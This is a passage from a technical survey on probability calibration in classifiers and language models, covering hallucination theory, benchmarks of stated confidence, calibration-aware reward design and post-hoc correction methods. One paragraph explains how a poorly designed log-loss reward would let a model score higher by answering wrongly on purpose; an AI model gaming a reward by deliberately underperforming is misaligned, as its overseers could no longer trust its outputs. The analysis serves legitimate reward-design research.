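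$$\log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(A)\bigr) - p(A)\log s,$$

and the slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$. If the model gives the set a total of 0.9 but only 0.7 of the text belongs to it, the slope is 0.2, so making $s$ slightly smaller lowers the loss. As long as the two numbers differ, a simple adjustment would improve the model, and training tends to find such adjustments.

Image classifiers also minimize log loss, yet they often become overconfident because they go through a limited training set many times, until they fit every label. Pretraining a language model uses so much text that the model sees most of it only once or a few times. Its loss on the training text therefore stays close to its loss on new text, where overconfidence raises the loss.

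The argument is limited to calibration at one threshold at a time, a weaker condition than a low ECE. It is also limited to how often a text occurs, whether or not it is true, so a base model should give a high probability to a popular misconception.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* deals with whole texts, but users care about what an answer means. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that base models are also calibrated over meanings when they answer without writing out their reasoning. The rate at which their sampled answers agree in meaning should then match how often they are right. The paper's experiments confirmed this, even for models with a billion parameters or fewer.

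A calibrated model can still make things up. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it spreads its probability over all the dates. When it generates an answer, it picks one of those dates, nearly always a wrong one, and writes it as fluently as a date it has seen many times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved this as a theorem, which Kalai and colleagues extended to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

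"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. None of the replies expressed doubt, so the model's uncertainty was visible only when they were compared.

### How post-training can spoil it

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely.

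Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but that replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and visibly worse afterwards. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

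The kind of post-training affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour responses that raters preferred. Only the last was badly calibrated. The argument about rescaling still applies to fine-tuning on examples, which uses log loss, but not to preference optimization, which uses a different loss.

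Some of the measured damage to calibration may come from the chat format rather than the training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format. Those studies therefore could not separate the effect of the format from that of the training. The format may matter because a model that habitually opens with "Certainly" or "Sure" has unusual first-token probabilities.

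Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade answers encourages language models to guess when they are unsure. Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

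Their remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $c$ of being right then expects

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is positive only if $c > t$. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of −1, and the model should abstain. They want developers to add such targets to established benchmarks, because a model that abstains honestly would still lose on those even if it did well on a separate test of hallucination.

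Guessing and overconfidence are somewhat different problems. Ordinary grading rewards guessing, but the score does not depend on the confidence a model states. Using that score as a training reward therefore does nothing to keep the stated confidence accurate.

Damani and colleagues did such a run with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. They trained it on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. After training, the ECE and the Brier score of the model's verbalized confidence were both 0.37, equal to its error rate, as happens when a model states 100% almost every time. The AUROC was 0.50, so the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

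They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their results are mixed. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the base model was nearly as confident as the trained model but much less accurate. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Confidence and difficulty in recent models

Few developers report calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found. Outside researchers mostly test verbalized confidence, which needs no special access.

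*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these tests, gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they were right only 59% of the time, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the Llama models, did not follow this pattern.

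Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy across tasks. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Given a person's sex and a minimum age, the model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true chance is calculated from US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models stated a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. With wide margins, they tended to be underconfident.

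The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, against 0.150 for the six chat models. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because several of the chat models were older and smaller, including Claude Haiku 3, which had the worst ECE at 0.267.

Difficulty also affected the results in a test of agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had three models attempt command-line jobs, such as configuring a server. Each model read the task and stated its chance of success before acting. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and by how many percentage points the average forecast exceeded it. TB2.1 is the harder of the two benchmarks.

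| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence | Success on TB2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but not by enough. Forecasts also differed less between models than success rates did. On one task, involving a web connection with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks, succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-9B but didn't forecast more success on average, so it was less overconfident.

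Some of the strongest models err in the other direction. ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 questions, 50 of each of four types: spatial puzzles, calculations, recalling an exact word from a well-known book, and facts that the model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They wrote the questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. Each of 15 models answered every question three times, with a stated probability for each answer.

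Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than the random-guess baseline of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Flash-Lite stated probabilities that were nearly all either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was very overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same Brier score but was right 82.7% of the time, so the volunteer's confidence must have matched the outcomes better, given the lower accuracy.

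More reasoning improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but the high setting did slightly worse, at 0.121. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent, did worse than some older ones.

Two features of the test affect these results. On the unknowable questions, models mostly gave 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, which suggests that the correct option was often the most plausible one. A model that truthfully reported having no information therefore looked underconfident. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models also refused many word-recall questions, mostly on copyright grounds. The test counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so these models' scores on those questions partly reflect their policy on copyrighted text.

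### Ranking without calibration

A model can be badly overconfident and still assign higher probabilities to the answers that are more likely to be right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example, from research mathematics. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each one, which had to be 50% or higher. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with web search, computation and several copies running in parallel. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was faulty. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs checked in Lean.

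On average it had given itself a 61.7% chance, which amounts to about 54 solved problems. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time. Yet the success rate rose with the stated chance:

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
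| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The AUROC was 0.714. Of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, the model solved 4 (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could not take the stated chances literally but would be wise to start with the problems where they were highest.

The model was clearly overconfident, but how well its probabilities ranked the problems is less certain. With only 9 successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10, and the successes were not independent because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Calibration is a condition on each stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster remains calibrated on problems selected by that probability, and the selection therefore does not explain the overconfidence. However, the study provides no evidence about problems to which the model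 would have given less than 50%.

A language model's confidence is not always useful for ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the humour of edited headlines, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.329. Fitting a correction curve to labelled examples reduced this to about 0.03, but a curve cannot add information that the confidence lacks, and the Brier score was still 0.235. Always stating 50% gives 0.25, so the corrected confidence was little help in deciding which ratings to trust.

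### Training models to state calibrated confidence

A direct remedy is to make the stated confidence part of the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model reason, answer, and then state a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier score of the confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

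$$\mathbb{E}(R) = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best confidence is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by giving a worse answer for the sake of better calibration.

Other rewards that look just as reasonable fail this test. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Adding a point for a right answer but replacing the Brier score with log loss only partly solves the problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, then has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. The model therefore scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.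 Combining the point for a right answer with the Brier score avoids this because the Brier penalty is never more than 1 point.

On HotpotQA, this reward lowered ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62%, about the same as after ordinary training. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still large.

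Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained with a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer stated with confidence $p$ and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This is the same as scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the squared error of the confidence, since $1 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors stated with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

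ConfTuner, a method by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, does without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the method reads the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each possible confidence value $i/N$, for example each whole percentage from 0 to 100. It then adjusts the model's weights to lower

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2,$$

the average Brier score over the values that the model might have stated. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, so nobody has to supply a correct confidence.

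Training on HotpotQA reduced ECE much more for some models than for others. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's average ECE across HotpotQA and four other collections fell from 0.277 to 0.108.

One obstacle for reinforcement learning is that models state only a few different values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values were high for wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually produces, so a value that it almost never states gets almost no feedback. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability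 that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the logit of value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose the right confidence for a hard question is 0.3, but the model states 0.3 only once in a thousand responses. The push toward 0.3 is then only a thousandth of the extra reward it would earn.

Training Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model changed how often it gave each of its few habitual confidence values until they matched its accuracy on average, but it did not learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

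AUROC did rise in the HotpotQA experiment. The two runs started from different models, one a base model and the other a finished reasoning model whose behavior was already established. The tasks also differed. A missing paragraph is a visible reason to doubt an answer, and a hard mathematics problem may not offer one.

To improve calibration, Wang, Luo and colleagues add a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and score each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each response's target confidence is halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which average to the true rate of 0.6. They then balance the examples so that each target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning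 only from the right ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this lowered calibration error and made confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while accuracy stayed similar.

Prompting can also improve calibration, without changing the model's weights. Fang and colleagues had models play a 50-round game that scored their stated confidence, then put the record of the game before each new question, with an instruction to think step by step. Average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the gain came from the instruction, which lowered ECE to 0.166 on its own, while the game alone lowered it only to 0.279. The instruction also raised accuracy from 64% to 78%, so calibration improved largely because the models were right more often.

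### Confidence signals inside the model

Training may improve calibration so quickly because the model already has information about its chance of being right but doesn't use it when it states its confidence as a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tests for this information in the activations of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. It uses linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.

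The first probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B its output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. The second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for that. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. (A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite.)

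A second experiment tested whether the confidence direction controls the model's stated confidence. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations raised Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to estimate the chance of a right answer and shifted the activations until the stated confidence matched, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Anyone with enough access to do this could also report the probe's estimate directly, so the experiment is more useful as evidence that the failure lies in how the model turns internal information into a stated number than as a repair.

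The claim that the two directions are unrelated is weaker than it sounds, because two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The similarity also depended on the method. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between the average activations of high and low cases, the similarity reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. In the combined setting, high confidence and right answers therefore tended to shift the activations in opposite directions. This suggests asking for the confidence in a separate prompt, although the models that Damani and colleagues trained gave both in one response and were well calibrated on HotpotQA.

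Guo, Gu and colleagues found that, before training, the last layers of their model tended to produce digits for high confidence whether the answer was right or wrong. Training lowered the digits for many of the wrong answers but left most of the internal representation unchanged, as one would expect if it mainly improved the model's use of a signal that was already there.

A calibrated model might detect whether it knows a particular fact, or it might only recognize that some kinds of question are hard. An ordinary calibration test can't distinguish between the two. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) separates them by comparing versions of the same model, saved at different points in pretraining, on questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly. An estimate based only on a question's difficulty would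 give both versions the same confidence.

On *Jeopardy!* quiz questions, agreement among Marin 8B's most likely answers had an AUROC of 0.886. A confidence estimator trained directly on the versions under test was only slightly better, at 0.890. On the questions where the versions differed, the AUROC fell to 0.760 for agreement and 0.825 for the trained estimator. Even these figures may overstate how well confidence tracks knowledge, because later versions are usually the ones that are right. On a similar set of trivia questions, a rule that only gave later versions more confidence had an AUROC of 0.783.

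Estimators trained on earlier versions of a model also performed worse than those trained on the versions being tested. A developer who updates a model should therefore measure its calibration again, even if the old confidence estimates were accurate.

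## Correcting probabilities with a fitted curve

The common post-hoc calibration methods all run the model on a calibration set, record each score with its label, fit a function from scores to probabilities, and apply that function to every new score. The score may be a logit, a softmax output or a language model's verbalized confidence.

The methods differ in the shapes the function can take. Temperature scaling fits a single number, while isotonic regression can fit almost as many values as there are examples.

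### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 4 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.982 at $T = 1$ and 0.881 at $T = 2$. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, and temperatures below 1 push them toward 0 and 1. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the correction cannot change the model's accuracy.

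The usual choice of $T$ is the value with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. For the earlier two-class network that is right 90% of the time, the best logit size was about 2.2, so if its logits have size 4, the best temperature is about $4/2.2 = 1.8$. In general, setting the slope of the log loss to zero gives the condition

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\, z_{ik},$$

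where $z_{i,y_i}$ is the logit of example $i$'s true class. The true classes must have, on average, the logit that the corrected probabilities predict. If the model is overconfident, the right side is too large, and a higher temperature lowers it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum.

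This correction is exactly right for some models. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives the example of naive Bayes, which treats every clue as independent. Suppose a spam filter of this type receives three copies of the same clue, which alone implies an 80% chance of spam, or odds of 4 to 1. The filter multiplies the three odds together, giving 64 to 1, and outputs 0.985. A temperature of 3 divides the logarithm of the odds by three and restores 0.8.

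Temperature scaling became popular after Guo and colleagues tested it in 2017. It reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and the ECEs of their two ImageNet networks from 0.063 to 0.020 and from 0.055 to 0.019. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same constant to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

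Temperature scaling fails if the model makes no errors on the calibration set, because the log loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, and the "corrected" model becomes completely certain. Even a model with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either smoothing the labels slightly or forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction cannot make a model more confident.

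A single constant also cannot correct errors that differ between classes or between low and high scores. With two classes, for example, temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 unchanged, even if only 30% of the cases with that score are positive. Even in very simple settings, the best correction is generally not a straight line in the logits, and Mattei and Loureiro call it an open question why temperature scaling works so well. The mismatch with human label shares that Dogah measured also appeared with isotonic regression in all nine comparisons, so it comes from fitting to single labels, and a more flexible curve would not remove it.

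A chatbot's temperature setting is the same constant, but users choose it by hand to vary the text, and software applies it to one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which raising the temperature makes the whole text more predictable over part of the range, because a first token with an uncertain continuation becomes less likely. Their proof that a higher temperature always increases uncertainty therefore applies to single classifications but not to generated text.

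### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a shift to the rescaling. It turns a raw score $z$ into

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}},$$

and fits $a$ and $b$ by minimizing log loss. In the two-class case, setting $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$ gives temperature scaling. John Platt introduced the method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose scores can be any real number and don't have a direct meaning as probabilities.

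The formula is exactly right if the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance, as Kull and colleagues show. Let the class means be $m_1$ and $m_0$ and the variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose both classes are equally common. The odds of class 1 at score $z$ are then the ratio of the two normal densities:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(z - m_0)^2 - (z - m_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma^2}\left(z - \frac{m_1 + m_0}{2}\right)\right)$$

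The squared terms in $z$ cancel, so the exponent is linear in $z$, as in Platt's formula. With means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 4, the slope $a$ is 0.5 and the shift is 0, so a score of 4 becomes a probability of 0.881. The scores don't have to be normal, as long as the log of the ratio of the two densities is linear in $z$.

If $z$ is a logit, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leave a calibrated model unchanged, but if $z$ is already a probability, no values of $a$ and $b$ do. The curve can then match the diagonal around 0.5 only with $a = 4$, which turns 0 into 0.12 and 1 into 0.88. Platt scaling can therefore make good probabilities worse. Kull and colleagues show two datasets on which it made both the log loss and the Brier score worse than no correction. Converting the probabilities to log odds first avoids this problem.

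Matrix scaling, the extension to many classes, replaces the vector of logits $z$ with $Wz + b$ and fits every entry of the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. With 100 classes, this means fitting 10,100 numbers.

### Beta calibration

Beta calibration takes a probability $s$ as input and fits three numbers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a \log s - b \log(1 - s) + c, \qquad a, b \ge 0$$

Kull and colleagues derived beta calibration by replacing the normal distributions in the argument for Platt scaling with beta distributions, which are confined to the range from 0 to 1. Since the formula is linear in $\log s$ and $-\log(1-s)$, ordinary logistic regression software can fit it. Setting $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that the simpler methods are special cases. Setting $a = b$ gives Platt scaling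 on the log-odds, and also setting $c = 0$ gives temperature scaling.

The extra number allows different corrections for low and high scores. The slope is determined by $a$ when $s$ is near 0, because $\log(1-s)$ is then close to 0, and by $b$ when $s$ is near 1. For example, if a classifier is overconfident only when it predicts the positive class, setting $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$ lowers a score of 0.982 to 0.880 but leaves a score of 0.018 at 0.018. Temperature scaling would have to change both scores by the same amount.

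On a plot of corrected against original log-odds, the beta calibration curve is roughly two straight pieces that meet at a score of 0.5. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows a case where the true curve also had two long straight pieces but bent at a different score, and beta calibration fitted it poorly. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recommends considering methods without a fixed formula when the required correction is complicated.

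### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the fraction of calibration examples in its bin that have label 1. It assumes no formula for the curve. The bins may have equal widths or hold equal numbers of examples.

Take a calibration set of six examples:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

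With two bins that meet at 0.5, every score below 0.5 becomes 1/3 and every score above it becomes 2/3, so 0.6 and 0.9 get the same output. With six bins of one example each, the outputs are the six labels, which match the calibration set perfectly but would predict new labels badly. In *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2025) describe this as a trade-off between predictive power and variance. They recommend choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the map on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

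A higher bin need not get a higher probability. In a small calibration set, chance can give the lower of two neighbouring bins the higher probability, and the correction then ranks less suspicious messages above more suspicious ones.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression lets the data determine the bins and rules out such reversals. It finds the values that solve

$$\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s_i) \le f(s_j) \text{ whenever } s_i \le s_j.$$

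The only assumption is that a higher score never means a lower chance of label 1. A simple procedure, known as pooling adjacent violators, gives the exact solution:

1. Sort the examples by score. If several have the same score, combine them and use their average label.
2. Start with each label as its own fitted value.
3. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, pool the two groups and give both the average of all their labels.
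4. Repeat until the values no longer decrease anywhere.

In the six-example set, the starting values are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The only pair out of order is the 1 at score 0.4 followed by the 0 at score 0.6. Pooling them gives 0.5 for both, so the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

Pooling can spread to earlier examples. If the example at 0.3 also had label 1, its value of 1 would be higher than the pooled value of 0.5 next to it. The procedure would then pool all three examples and assign 2/3 to the scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6.

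Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity*, define the same solution geometrically. If we plot the running total of positive labels against the number of examples so far, the heights here are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The fitted values are the slopes of a string stretched tightly along the underside of these points. Between the second and fourth examples, the string rises from 0 to 1 over two steps, so its slope is 0.5. Sorting the examples takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and the rest takes time proportional to $n$.

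The fit determines values only at the calibration scores. Between two neighboring scores, any value that keeps the order fits equally well, and common software draws a straight line between them. A score of 0.35 would then get a probability of 0.25. Beyond the last calibration score, the last value is usually repeated, so a new example with a score of 0.95 gets a probability of exactly 1.

That certainty is based on two examples. If the true rate of label 1 at such scores were 70%, there would still be a 49% chance that both had label 1. If the new example has label 0, its log loss is infinite, and so is the average over any test set that contains it.

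However much calibration data it has, isotonic regression outputs a 1 whenever the example with the highest score has label 1, because no example has a higher score and a label that could pull the value down. With a good classifier, the highest-scoring example nearly always has label 1. On a census dataset with 16,281 test records, Vovk and colleagues found that isotonic regression often had infinite log loss, and always did when it corrected a support vector machine.

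Some users limit the outputs to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, but the cost of a confident error then depends on an arbitrary choice of limit. Platt's method has a built-in safeguard. It replaces the labels 1 and 0 by slightly less extreme targets, so that with $k_1$ positive and $k_0$ negative calibration examples every output lies between

$$\frac{1}{k_0 + 2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k_1 + 1}{k_1 + 2}.$$

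For the six examples, these limits are 0.2 and 0.8. Venn-ABERS prediction also avoids relying on the calibration labels alone, by fitting isotonic regression once with each possible label for the new example.

### Effects on the chosen class and the ranking

A correction can change which class has the highest probability, or how examples rank from least to most likely. The table covers two-class problems in which the model chooses the more likely class.

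| Method | Numbers fitted | Keeps the chosen class | Keeps the ranking of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Platt scaling on logits | 2 | Only if $b = 0$ | Yes, if $a > 0$ |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Not in general | Yes, unless $a = b = 0$ |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | Not in general | No, it creates ties and may reverse bins |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Not in general | Creates ties but no reversals |

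With more than two classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes within each example but can change which of two examples has the more confident answer. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 0.79, and logits of 1.2, 0 and −10 give 0.77. At $T = 2$ these become 0.58 and 0.64. The first falls more because two other classes have non-negligible probability, compared with one in the second example. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly change the AUROC of a model's confidence, although it leaves accuracy unchanged.

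Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that keeps the chosen class for every possible input. The methods in the table that fit separate curves, such as isotonic regression, usually treat a problem with $K$ classes as $K$ yes-or-no problems and then rescale the results to sum to 1. This can easily change the chosen class, and Guo and colleagues found that it tended to lower accuracy.

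Changing the predicted class is sometimes an improvement. If a classifier labels too many emails as spam, a negative shift in Platt scaling moves the borderline cases to the correct class. But a developer who has already tested a model's decisions may prefer a correction that doesn't change them.

### Calibration without assumptions about the distribution

A curve fitted to enough data may seem bound to give calibrated probabilities eventually. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that for many methods no such guarantee is possible without assumptions about the data. They call a corrected predictor $h$ calibrated to within $\varepsilon$, with an allowed failure rate of $\alpha$, if

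$$\Pr\bigl(\,|\mathbb{E}(Y \mid h(X)) - h(X)| \le \varepsilon\,\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

They require this for every distribution and every original model, with an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. They prove that no one-to-one correction, meaning one that gives different scores different probabilities, can meet this requirement. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration are all one-to-one.

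The proof compares two sources of data that are almost impossible to tell apart. In the first, every message has a 50% chance of being spam whatever its score, and no two messages have the same score. The second is an enormous archive of labeled messages collected from the first, which supplies both the calibration set and the new message. The true frequency of spam at any score is 0.5 in the first source, but in the archive it is either 0 or 1, because each score belongs to a single message with a fixed label.

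A margin of error that is valid for every distribution must nearly always include the archive's values of 0 or 1. Data from the archive look the same as data from the original source, so the margin must be just as wide for the source. Gupta and colleagues show that the margin $\varepsilon$ must be at least $(0.5 - \alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the failure rate. With a failure rate of 10%, this minimum is 0.2, no matter how many calibration examples there are.

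Binning avoids the problem because many messages share each output. The fraction of spam in a bin is about 0.5 in both cases, and one can estimate it by counting. For $B$ bins chosen without looking at the labels, Gupta and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ every bin satisfies

$$|\pi_b - \hat{\pi}_b| \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \hat{V}_b \log(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3 \log(3B/\alpha)}{N_b},$$

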